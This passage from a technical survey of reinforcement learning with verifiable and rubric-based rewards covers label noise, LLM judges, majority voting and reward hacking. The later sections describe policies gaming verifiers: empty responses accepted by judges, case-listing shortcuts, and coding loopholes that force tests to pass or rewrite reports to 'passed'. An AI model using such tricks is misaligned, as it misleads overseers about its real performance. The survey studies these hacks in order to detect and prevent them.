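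*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* points out that a label influences training only if some answer sampled from the policy matches it. The wrong labels in the maths dataset were the model's own mistakes, so matches were common. The model's average reward was 149% higher on the wrong labels than on the correct ones.

Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of errors made by human annotators. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected mistakes in 372 (62%) of them. Five base models trained on the original labels scored 5–12% lower than the same models trained on the corrected ones. This is probably the most realistic evidence in the dispute that label errors harm training, though the error rate was high and 600 examples are few for training.

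These results do not refute those of Lv and colleagues, whose errors were random flips and whose data did not have the contamination problem. Zhu and Kang object that random flips are a poor model of a rule-based verifier, which always returns the same verdict for the same response. Their objection seems right when the errors come from wrong reference answers. But a fixed error can still act like a random one if it is unrelated to anything the policy can learn to produce.

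Even purely random flips can lower accuracy substantially when training is short. In experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues, Qwen3-0.6B scored 74.3% on GSM8K with exact rewards, 69.4% at a J of 0.7 and 62.2% at a J of 0.3. They trained for a fixed number of passes with a KL penalty and without clipping. *Checking the Checkers* describes a short test in which restoring the clipping raised the score under noise by about 6 points, so part of the drop may come from the training setup.

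*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether more computation can make up for a noisy verifier. Increasing the number of answers per prompt gave sharply diminishing returns, and the gap in accuracy persisted. This is evidence against relying on more samples alone, but it is a weaker test of the claim that noise changes only the rate of learning. More answers per prompt make the estimate of each update more precise, but the average gap between correct and wrong answers stays at $J/\sigma$. Under the theory, noisy training needs more steps, which larger groups of answers don't provide.

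### Leaky tests in a real suite

Most of these experiments used planted errors, but *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (July 2026) tested errors that already exist in MBPP's own test suite. It trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP tasks in two groups of runs. One group was rewarded using the original tests, about three per task, and the other using automatically generated tests, about 105 per task. Each group had five runs of 400 steps, with the same tasks, random seeds and training settings. The researcher preregistered the main comparisons, fixing the analysis before seeing the data.

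Both groups were scored on held-out tasks with the larger test set. The runs trained on the larger test set scored 0.20 percentage points higher than those trained on the original tests, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74. This was within the preregistered limit of 1.5 points for calling the original tests no worse. The difference was also within this limit for two other small models, from the DeepSeek and Llama families.

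The original tests nonetheless rewarded bad code, inflating the training reward by 8.37 points. An audit of all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger test set found that 47.57% had real bugs. The rest failed because of problems with the tests, such as an incorrect extra test. In the other two model families, the shares with real bugs were 45% and 63%.

The share of false positives was already at its long-run level in the first training steps, and it did not grow when training continued to 800 steps. The models had produced the same wrong programs before training, and none of the programs in the largest category of errors showed signs of deliberate exploitation. This suggests that training kept rewarding mistakes the policy already made, without teaching it to make more of them.

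These errors are systematic by the usual definition, since a given wrong program passes every time, but each gap in the tests was specific to one task. A program that gets past weak tests for sorting a list does not help on a task about dates, whereas "python" earned a reward on every question. The original tests also generally still accepted correct programs, unlike the wrong labels that Zhu and Kang studied, so the policy could still learn the right solution. Larger models or longer training might find weaknesses that many tasks share, and an experiment with models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters cannot rule this out.

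A small audit before training largely predicted which tasks would produce the most false positives. The researcher sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the larger set. Across tasks, this count had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the number of false positives rewarded during training. Repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of those false positives.

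## Rewarding answers that no program can check

Medical advice, research reports and stories have no stored result to match and no tests to run, but developers can still train on them if a model supplies the reward. A model acting as a judge can compare each answer with a reference answer or score it against a list of criteria. On problems with short answers but no known solutions, developers can also reward the policy for giving consistent answers. All of these rewards measure quality only indirectly, and they fail in different ways.

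### Comparing with a reference answer

The closest substitute for an answer matcher is a language model that is given the prompt, the policy's answer and a reference answer from an expert or a stronger model. It can return pass or fail for short answers and usually gives a score for long ones. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had such a model score answers from 1 to 10 against the reference, then rescaled the score to between 0 and 1.

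This reward estimates how well an answer matches the reference, so it is a good measure of quality only if the reference is correct and complete. One science question in the paper's training data is whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and the answer is supposed to include reasons and examples. The reference answer is one sentence saying ethanol. A judge that graded strictly against it would give full marks to an answer with no explanation. Where several good answers exist, as with a treatment plan, the same judge may mark one down for differing from the reference. The judge can also make mistakes, as the model used as a verifier on MATH-500 did.

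A reference answer still helps a lot. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, and tested it on 1,000 others. The policy scored 23.9% when its judge saw only the prompt and the answer, and 31.7% when the judge also saw an expert reference answer. Training the model to imitate these references gave 20.4%. The references were therefore more useful for judging the policy's own answers than as text to copy, roughly the opposite of what Sharma and colleagues found with GPT-4's answers.

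### Scoring against a rubric

A rubric breaks the judgement into separate criteria. If criterion $j$ has weight $w_j$, and the judge's verdict $c_j$ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

With a single criterion and a program in place of the judge, this is the ordinary RLVR reward.

The formula estimates the weighted share of the listed criteria that an answer meets. That can differ from quality because the judge gets a verdict wrong, because the list leaves something out, or because minor merits outweigh a serious fault. A question from the paper's medical data shows the last problem. It asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives $40 \times 65 \times 0.3 = 780$ milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends starting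 with about 150, because rapid overcorrection is risky. Suppose an answer calculates the 780 correctly and recommends giving all of it. Here is how it does on four of the criteria, with the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used for the weighted sum:

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 1.0 | Yes |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | 0.7 | Yes |
| Uses the patient's data accurately | 0.7 | Yes |
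| Recommends about 150 mEq in the first four hours | 1.0 | No |

The answer with a dose five times too high gets a reward of $2.4/3.4 = 0.71$. An answer that gives only the right dose gets $1.0/3.4 = 0.29$, so training would favour the overdose. The full rubric has seven criteria, including some about overcorrection, and would lower the first answer's score to about 0.5. But even a longer list can't cover everything. An answer could get full marks on all seven criteria and still say that the patient needs no further blood tests, because no criterion mentions monitoring.

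For their main experiments, Gunjal and colleagues used about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini the science ones, both using the reference answers. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria per prompt. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, with 16 answers per prompt and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In one version, the judge checked each criterion separately and the formula combined the verdicts. In another, it read the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10, which worked better overall. Compared with a judge that had neither rubric nor reference, the single-score version gave relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a hard multiple-choice science test. Using the same four generic criteria for every prompt worked less well.

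The smaller experiment on HealthBench prompts separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference. All the rubric rows use the single-score version.

| Source of the training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge alone | 23.9% |
| Judge with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Judge with a model's rubric, written without the reference | 32.0% |
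| Judge with a human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Judge with a model's rubric, written from the reference | 35.9% |

The paper describes even the weakest rubric as significantly better than a plain reference, but the difference is 0.3 points. Two set-ups that appear nearly identical scored 35.9% and 37.2% in separate comparisons, so a gap of about a point is weak evidence that one method is better. The advantage of about four points for a rubric written from the reference is more convincing.

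The choice of criteria seems to matter more than their weights. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%, while removing the importance labels instead raised it to 38.8%. Removing the "pitfall" criteria, which cover likely mistakes, made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that models are bad at predicting which mistakes a policy will make.

GPT-4o-mini also graded the policies in the main comparison, so part of the HealthBench gain may come from answers that this judge overrates. The smaller gain on GPQA is harder to explain that way because its questions have known answers.

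Splitting a judgement into criteria should reduce random error. If a judge gets 10% of its verdicts wrong and the errors are independent, the error in the reward has a standard deviation of about 0.3 with one criterion and about 0.11 with eight equally weighted criteria. This fits the finding that rubrics helped most with the smallest judge, which had 7 billion parameters, where they raised the trained policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7%. But with a 14-billion-parameter judge the score rose by only 0.1 points, and one judge's errors are unlikely to be independent, since a confident tone in an answer can affect every verdict on it.

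When the answers in a group are otherwise equal, GRPO turns a single wrong verdict into a full-sized update, just as it does with small amounts of partial credit. *RAR^2* (2026) addresses this by collecting several verdicts from the judge on each criterion, estimating the criterion's reliability, and dropping unreliable criteria. The method beat strong baselines on three benchmarks and agreed better with experts' assessments. Repeated verdicts expose inconsistency, but not bias or omissions from the rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures errors in the verdicts separately from faults in the rubric.

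### Rubrics that models write and revise

Writing a rubric by hand for every prompt is expensive, so models write most rubrics and can copy mistakes from their source material. The boric acid question also asks how "immulcifiers" affect solubility, apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers". The generated rubric gives a weight of 4 out of 5 to explaining what immulcifiers do.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes methods in which a model compares a strong answer with a weak one and turns the differences into criteria. These criteria are more likely to separate good answers from bad ones, but they depend on the judgment of whoever decided which answer was stronger.

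Even a good rubric becomes less useful during training, because a criterion stops affecting the update once every answer in a group meets it. *EvoRubrics* (2026) describes the opposite problem early in training, when a strict rubric gives all answers uniformly low scores, so it trains a rubric writer alongside the policy. *RARE* (2026) replaces only the criteria that no longer distinguish between answers, and has the judge rescore the same answers before the policy updates. It keeps the number of criteria and their maximum scores fixed, so the reward always runs from 0 to 1. But a reward of 0.8 means something different after the criteria change, so the policy can improve steadily while the reward curve stays flat.

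*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) gives an idea of how much revising a rubric adds. Averaged over eight benchmarks, its evolving rubrics beat fixed ones from GPT-4.1 by 2.0 points, fixed ones from the much smaller Qwen3-8B by 2.9, and a conventional reward model by 9.5. Fixed rubrics from Qwen3-8B therefore beat the reward model by about 6.6 points, so most of the 9.5-point gain came from using a rubric rather than from revising it.

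A policy that is rewarded for meeting its own rubric could learn to write a few trivial criteria. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), which has the model write a rubric before its answer and rewards the answer for meeting it, counters this with a second reward based on an outside rubric. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) instead rewards the rubric writer for the share of its criteria that are valid, and judges validity by linking the criteria to correct final answers. This ties the rubric to something outside the model, but it requires problems whose answers a program can check.

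Chen and colleagues cite a proof that, for any finite fixed set of criteria, there is some true reward that the criteria completely fail to capture. They use it to argue against single-number rewards, but it seems at least as strong an argument against fixed rubrics. Still, we can infer little from a worst-case result about how often ordinary rubrics miss something important.

### Majority votes and confidence

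With no reference and no trusted judge, developers can build a reward from the policy's own answers. The usual method is majority voting, mostly on maths problems without known solutions:

1. The policy answers the same problem several times.
2. The most common final answer becomes the label.
3. Every answer that matches the label gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0.

Majority voting estimates which answer the policy gives most often, so it helps only where that answer tends to be right. Suppose each sample is right 60% of the time and all the wrong samples agree with each other. A majority of 15 samples is then right 79% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right 98% of the time. If each sample is right only 40% of the time and the wrong samples still agree, these figures fall to 21% and 2%. More samples reduce the variance of the vote, but in this case they make a wrong label more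 likely. If the wrong answers are instead scattered over a dozen results, the right answer wins a vote of 15 samples more than 90% of the time.

Training then strengthens whichever answer won. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows that each round of exact optimisation multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\tau}$. At $\tau = 1$, three rounds raise a 60% majority to 80%, 92% and 97%. The policy's accuracy follows the same figures if the majority is right, but falls from 40% to 20%, 8% and 3% if it is wrong. The measured reward rises identically in both cases, so it can't show whether accuracy is rising or falling.

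He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems. At first, training with majority voting matched or beat training on the true answers, but accuracy later fell while the measured reward kept rising. They varied the temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples, but even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

Confidence rewards also failed. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, because each extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low entropy, meaning little uncertainty about the next token, encouraged repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict. In a test on 25 single problems, training on such a reward changed whether the model's top answer was right in only three cases, and in the rest it just made the model more confident.

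The number of problems made a large difference. Over 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation based on parameters that affect every problem, such as a general preference for a certain number. With $N$ problems, each one gets only $1/N$ of the training, so it settles slowly on its own answer. The shared parameters collect a signal from all the problems at once. While most problems are undecided, a small shared push can tip some votes, which strengthens the push, until the policy gives the same answer to everything. In a simplified model, this happens above roughly

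$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,G}$$

problems, where $\delta$ is the size of the initial random push, $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared effect, and $G$ gets smaller as the policy starts out more confident. With three samples per problem and initial majorities of 60%, $G$ is about 0.7. For illustration, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.1$ give a limit of about 660 problems, and doubling $\lambda$ cuts it to about 165. If the initial majorities exceed 79%, the model predicts no collapse at any size. Ding's experiments with a small neural network support the mechanism, since removing the shared effect prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back. The quantitative predictions were poor, and they underestimated how often the network would collapse.

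This makes majority voting better suited to adapting a model to a small set of test problems than to large-scale training. When He and colleagues trained on 40 competition problems, accuracy improved on those problems and on another competition, with no collapse. Scores on other tests rose even after training on 32 problems for which the majority was almost always wrong. The policy can't have gained by learning the right answers to those 32. He and colleagues think that greater confidence carries over to problems where the model's most frequent answer is right. Learning to put the answer in the expected format could also explain some of the gain, as it may in Zhu and Kang's experiments with wrong labels.

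In *RESTRAIN*, Yu, Su and colleagues (2025) try to make the vote less decisive. Their method gives some weight to less common answers, penalises every answer when no candidate gets enough votes, and puts less weight on prompts where the starting model disagreed with itself. Averaged over six tests, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 38.0% before training, 42.2% after training with plain voting, 51.0% with RESTRAIN and 51.4% with true labels. The near-tie between RESTRAIN and true labels depends on the two science tests. On the four maths tests, plain voting averaged 40.0%, RESTRAIN 46.1% and true labels 49.0%, so RESTRAIN closed about two-thirds of the gap between plain voting and true labels.

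Voting needs short answers that can match, so it doesn't extend to essays. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) rewards an answer for being probable under a separate model. AI judges preferred the trained version of Qwen2.5-0.5B to the original in about 70% of comparisons when the separate model was a much larger one from Google's Gemma family. The figure was 63% when the original Qwen model did the scoring and 56% when the scoring model had random weights, so part of the gain didn't come from the scoring model's knowledge. The reward estimates how typical an answer is of the scoring model's writing, so at best the policy learns to write like that model, and an excellent but unusual answer scores badly. The trained policy won only 44% of comparisons against a DPO-trained one, although the paper describes its method as matching DPO.

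### Combining several rewards

A general assistant has to both solve equations and write reports, so developers combine rewards. The simplest way is to give each kind of prompt its own reward. *Kimi K2* (2025), a report on an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes training with automatic checks on some tasks and the model's own rubric-based critiques on others. The announcement on Kimi's website gives maths and competition coding as examples of tasks checked automatically, and research reports as an example of tasks the model critiqued. DeepSeek also combined automatic checks with preference reward models in the final stage of training R1. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites later technical reports from DeepSeek and Xiaomi as signs that large-scale training now uses rubrics, model judgements and programs.

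A single rubric can also use both programs and judges. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) has a program score each criterion it can check and a judge score the rest. For example, a program would check a word limit, while a judge would assess clarity. In the paper's audits, this division reduced the false positives that a policy could exploit, without making the scoring less accurate.

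When some prompts are scored by a check and others by a rubric, standard GRPO puts all rewards on the same scale because it divides by the standard deviation within each prompt's group. Rubric scores between 0.70 and 0.75 then produce updates about as large as passes and failures do. *Olmo 3* dropped this division. Without it, a check with a standard deviation of 0.5 produces advantages ten times as large as a rubric with a standard deviation of 0.05, so the check would dominate training even if half the prompts used the rubric.

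Other pipelines combine several rewards for the same answer. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains a model to write research reports. Its reward is a weighted sum of a rubric score, which has the largest weight, and rewards for format, citations and use of search. For questions about images, *V-Rubrics* (2026) combines a rubric score with a pass-or-fail check of the final answer.

The influence of each reward in such a sum depends on how much it varies within a group, as well as on its weight. Suppose half the answers pass a check, and rubric scores between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the two are unrelated and have equal weights, the check accounts for 96% of the variance in the total. If the developer leaves the same rubric scores on a scale from 1 to 10, the rubric accounts for 76%.

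The balance between the check and the rubric also changes from one prompt to the next. When all eight answers to a hard problem fail the check, only their rubric scores differ. GRPO divides those differences by their standard deviation, which cancels the rubric's weight even if it is only 0.01, and so trains the policy to favor better-written wrong answers.

A gate avoids this by counting the quality score only if the answer passes the check. Suppose a wrong answer has a rubric score of 0.9 and a correct one 0.3. With 30% of the weight on the check and 70% on the rubric, the wrong answer gets 0.63 and the correct one 0.51. With a gate, they get 0 and 0.3. But on hard problems, rewards become as rare as with the check alone, and a correct answer that the check wrongly rejects gets no credit for its quality.

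*V-Rubrics* applies a similar rule to serious mistakes, so that failing a pitfall criterion cancels the credit for both the final answer and the rest of the rubric. Such a rule would reduce the overdose answer's reward from 0.71 to zero, but it also makes a judge's errors more damaging. With five such criteria and a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, a faultless answer would lose its whole reward 23% of the time.

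Chen and colleagues describe another remedy, PAPO, which normalises each reward separately within the group before adding them up. The weights then work as intended whatever scale each reward started on. But if eight reports have equally good citations and their citation scores differ only because the judge is inconsistent, PAPO scales that noise up to the same size as real differences in the other rewards.

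## Detecting and limiting reward hacking

A policy can raise its reward without writing better answers. To detect when this happens, researchers compare the reward, called the proxy score, with a more reliable measure not used in training, called the gold score.

### The rise and fall of true quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compared the two scores in the InstructGPT setting. Human labels would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs of answers instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a policy against each small model and also recorded the large model's score.

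The proxy score kept rising during training, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If $d$ is the square root of the policy's KL from its starting point, the gold score under reinforcement learning roughly follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how quickly optimisation improves the answers at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly further optimisation spoils them. The gold score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. If $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$, the peak is at a KL of 7.4, and the score is back at its starting level by a KL of 55. Reducing $\beta$ by a fifth moves the peak to a KL of 20 and makes it about a third higher.

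Best-of-$n$ sampling follows a similar curve, $d(\alpha - \beta d)$. The researchers chose this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then predicted the scores for up to 60,000. But both formulas are fits to data, and the one for reinforcement learning breaks down near $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

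Random noise in the reward doesn't easily explain the fall. Suppose the proxy is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. Each extra point of proxy score then brings half a point of quality on average, so the proxy overstates the gain, but average quality still rises. Gao and colleagues conclude that their reward models had errors of another kind, or noise with a different distribution. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly splits an AI judge's score into true quality, bias and noise, and defines hacking as optimisation that increases the bias while true quality stays the same or falls.

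DPO has no separate reward model, but it is still prone to overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the gold score and found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO-style training. Correcting for length changed the results but did not stop the decline in the gold score, and may have made it worse.

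Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same curve with rubric-based rewards. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge from another family, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers to a separate set of medical questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak by step 600.

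A fixed bias in either judge would shift its curve up or down, but it couldn't make one curve fall while the other rose. The stronger judge might still have a bias that grows as the policy's style changes. Yang and colleagues therefore examined the answers and the wrongly credited criteria, and found signs of template-like shortcuts in both.

### Verifiers that accept empty answers

Replacing a rule-based answer matcher with a language model makes the check more flexible but gives the policy more to exploit. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, compared the two on maths. More than 99% of the answers that the rules accepted were correct, but on average the rules rejected 14% of correct answers. They rejected a larger share of correct answers when stronger models wrote them, apparently because stronger models solve problems whose answers are harder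 to match.

The researchers then combined the two kinds of verifier, using rules to check each answer first and a small language model to recheck only the answers the rules rejected. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO against several such combinations. In the table, precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers accepted, both measured on a fixed set of answers that the rules had rejected. The maths score averages six tests at the best point of each run.

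| Second verifier | Precision | Recall | Maths score | Hacking during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (rules only) | – | – | 55.1 | No |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 68% | 49% | 58.3 | No |
| The same model, fine-tuned to verify | 73% | 62% | 58.1 | Yes |
| General-Verifier | 90% | 86% | 57.8 | No |

Fine-tuning made the small verifier more accurate on the fixed answers, but the policy learned to exploit it. After about 450 iterations, the training reward rose sharply above the grades that GPT-4o gave to 1,000 sampled answers per checkpoint. The policy was submitting a single symbol or long stretches of meaningless text, and its accuracy then collapsed. The best score in the table comes from before the collapse and so doesn't reflect it.

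Testing the verifiers on known tricks did not fully predict which ones the policies would exploit either. One kind of misleading opening fooled the fine-tuned verifier 35% of the time, and the original model and General-Verifier 22% of the time each, yet the policies trained against the last two never exploited this weakness. A policy learns a trick only if it happens to produce the trick and is then rewarded for it, so a weakness can stay hidden in one run and appear in a longer one.

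Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, started from a similar collapse. The judge in their run, Qwen2.5-72B, had the correct answer but still rewarded short openings that contained no solution. They then gave a range of judges ten responses without content, some only a punctuation mark or a blank space. The table shows how often each judge accepted them on questions from many subjects.

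| Judge | Average over ten empty responses | Most successful response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.0% | 73.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| Omni-Judge (trained verifier) | 19.6% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| General-Verifier (trained verifier) | 4.6% | 26.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |

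These judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The rates also vary with the questions. General-Verifier accepted a blank space as an answer 66.8% of the time on the MATH problems.

A policy earns more reward from empty responses than from real attempts if the judge accepts the empty ones more often. For example, if a judge accepts an empty response 70% of the time, a policy that solves 40% of problems earns more by leaving its answers empty. Even a low acceptance rate matters on problems that the policy never solves, because an accepted empty response earns the only reward in its group and GRPO gives it a large positive advantage.

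These results also weaken the case for using GPT-4o as a gold standard. Huang and colleagues found that its judgments closely matched those of two human annotators on 200 answers, but those were ordinary answers. If GPT-4o also accepted some of the meaningless answers, the true gap in their collapsed run was larger than they measured.

### Listing cases instead of finding the rule

A deterministic program can have the same problem if it tests only part of what the task requires. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks in which a model has to find a general rule from examples. A task might describe train 0, which has a red car and goes east, and another train, which has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car". But a verifier that checks only whether the answer sorts the given trains correctly will also accept "train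 0 goes east", which contains no rule.

Searching for one correct wording would not work, because the same rule can take many forms. The researchers instead test whether an answer survives a change of names:

1. The model writes one answer, and the verifier checks it on the original trains.
2. A program gives every train and car a new name but leaves the colours and other properties alone.
3. The verifier checks the same answer on the renamed trains.

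A real rule passes both checks, while an answer that lists trains by name passes only the first, which identifies it as a shortcut. Some models wrote the list in the form of a rule by naming individual cars inside it, and the test detects these answers too.

On 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 took the shortcut 4 times, GPT-5 mini 83 times at its highest reasoning effort, and GPT-5 nano 368 times. On the hardest quarter of the tasks, GPT-5 nano found a real rule 3% of the time, but its score under the ordinary check would have been about 77%. The older GPT-4 models and the Ministral models never took the shortcut.

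Helff and colleagues attribute the difference to RLVR. The comparison between models is weak evidence for this because OpenAI has not published how it trained its models, so the researchers had to presume how. Two Olmo 3 models trained with RLVR also took no shortcuts, although Olmo 3.1, which had longer RLVR training, took 13. More reasoning effort increased both real solutions and shortcuts. On the hardest tasks, GPT-5 mini's real success rate rose from 8% at low effort to 44% at high effort, while its shortcuts rose from none to 59 of 250.

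Their training experiment is much stronger evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, one with the ordinary check as its reward and one with the renamed check. The copy trained on the ordinary check began to score differently on the two checks around step 250, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. The copy trained on the renamed check had similar scores on both throughout.

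### Better rubric scores, worse answers

With rubrics, hacking can come from the judge's wrong verdicts or from the rubric itself. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measures the first kind. Every 25 steps, the researchers listed the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the weighted share that three frontier models all rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed at 15–21% on medical prompts and 19–28% on science prompts.

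The share may have risen partly because real improvements had run out, leaving mostly mistakes among the new credits. But HealthBench scores showed a similar pattern. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

About a third of the wrongly awarded credits went to answers that met only part of a criterion, for example by giving a drug's dose but not its side effects when the criterion required both. In most of the rest, the judge inferred a claim that wasn't in the answer or accepted a related point instead of the required one. The mix of errors hardly changed during training or between judges, so the policies seem to have produced more of the same mistakes and no new kinds.

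Training with a stronger judge did not fix the flaws in the rubrics. On medical prompts, frontier judges using the rubric chose the answers of the policy trained with the strong judge over those of its starting model 85.8% of the time. When the same models judged the answers without a rubric, they chose the starting model's answers 78.4% of the time. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

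This probably happened because about 90% of the rubric weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% rewarded it for being correct or leaving something out. Longer answers with more claims meet more criteria, even if more of the claims are false. The HealthBench result is also less reassuring for this reason, because HealthBench is a set of rubrics too, with 76% of its weight on things to include. People did not compare the answers, so the judges' bias against long answers could account for some of the reversal, but it wouldn't explain the increase in incorrect claims.

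### Misbehaviour beyond the task

Reward hacking may also affect a model's behaviour outside the task on which it learned to hack. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) links hacking to "emergent misalignment", which means broad misbehaviour that grows out of narrow training. The paper's coding environments had three loopholes, which let a program make every equality test come out true, exit with a success code before the tests ran, or change the test report to "passed".

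These hacks interfere with the checking, so a single hack can earn a reward on every task. They therefore resemble the trigger words in the planted-error experiments more than the gaps in MBPP's tests, each of which helped on only one task. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes research environments, separate from production training, that have the same three loopholes. It excludes problems that Claude Sonnet 4.5 can solve in one try, and tracks the hacking rate and the KL divergence as the policy trains.

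Repairing the tests stops further rewards for a hack but doesn't undo what the policy has already learned. If such hacks can spread into other behaviour, a developer who finds one should also test the model on unrelated tasks, or go back to a checkpoint from before the hack appeared.

### Stricter checks and hidden tests

The best time to fix a verifier is before the policy trains on it. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) does this by fuzzing, or sending a verifier many unusual inputs to look for ones it wrongly accepts. The paper points out that a verifier may reward broken code if it runs only tests the model can see, or takes the program's printed output as proof of success. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in rubrics before reinforcement learning starts.

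Hidden tests make it harder to write a program that just returns the expected outputs. They still need to cover enough cases, since a policy can learn from the reward alone which incomplete solutions pass.

Helff and colleagues' renamed check shows how well a stricter test can work. It takes little compute because the same program checks the answer again. But someone has to find a change that breaks shortcuts but not real solutions, which is harder for an essay than for a logic puzzle. The experiment measured hacking only as the gap between the two checks, so it would have missed any trick that passes both.

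Zhao and colleagues retrained their judge to reject empty responses. They took the first sentence of each of 20,000 model-written solutions, labelled these sentences as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. The retrained 7-billion-parameter judge accepted almost none of the ten empty responses on the mixed-subject questions and still agreed closely with people on ordinary answers. The 32-billion-parameter version still accepted up to about 5% on another dataset.

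Asking the judge to reason first did not reliably help, and neither did taking a majority vote over several verdicts, since the error is systematic. Removing the question from the judge's prompt helped substantially, though it would remove context that some answers need.

### A second judge and early stopping

A judge held out of training can reveal hacking that the training reward cannot. Yang and colleagues' stronger judge cost about 20 times as much to run as their training judge, so using it only for periodic checks would be much cheaper than scoring every answer with it. If a run scores 2,048 answers per step, grading 1,000 answers with the stronger judge every 20 steps adds about half to the cost of judging.

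A second judge used to detect reward hacking should come from a different model family, to reduce the chance of shared biases, and developers should keep its scores out of the reward. If they train on those scores, or use them to choose among many runs, the second judge becomes another proxy that can be exploited.

The simplest response to a falling gold score is to stop training and keep the best checkpoint. In Yang and colleagues' science run, that checkpoint scored 67.5%, while the average over steps 400 to 600 was 50.4%. Stopping early also saves computation, but it gives up any real progress the policy might still have made on other kinds of prompt.

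*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* proposes a stopping signal that needs no second judge. The policy writes answers $o$ to a prompt $x$ with the rubric $C$ in view, and the researchers compare how probable those answers are with and without the rubric:

$$\text{gap} = \text{average of}\;\big[\log \pi(o \mid x) - \log \pi(o \mid x, C)\big],$$

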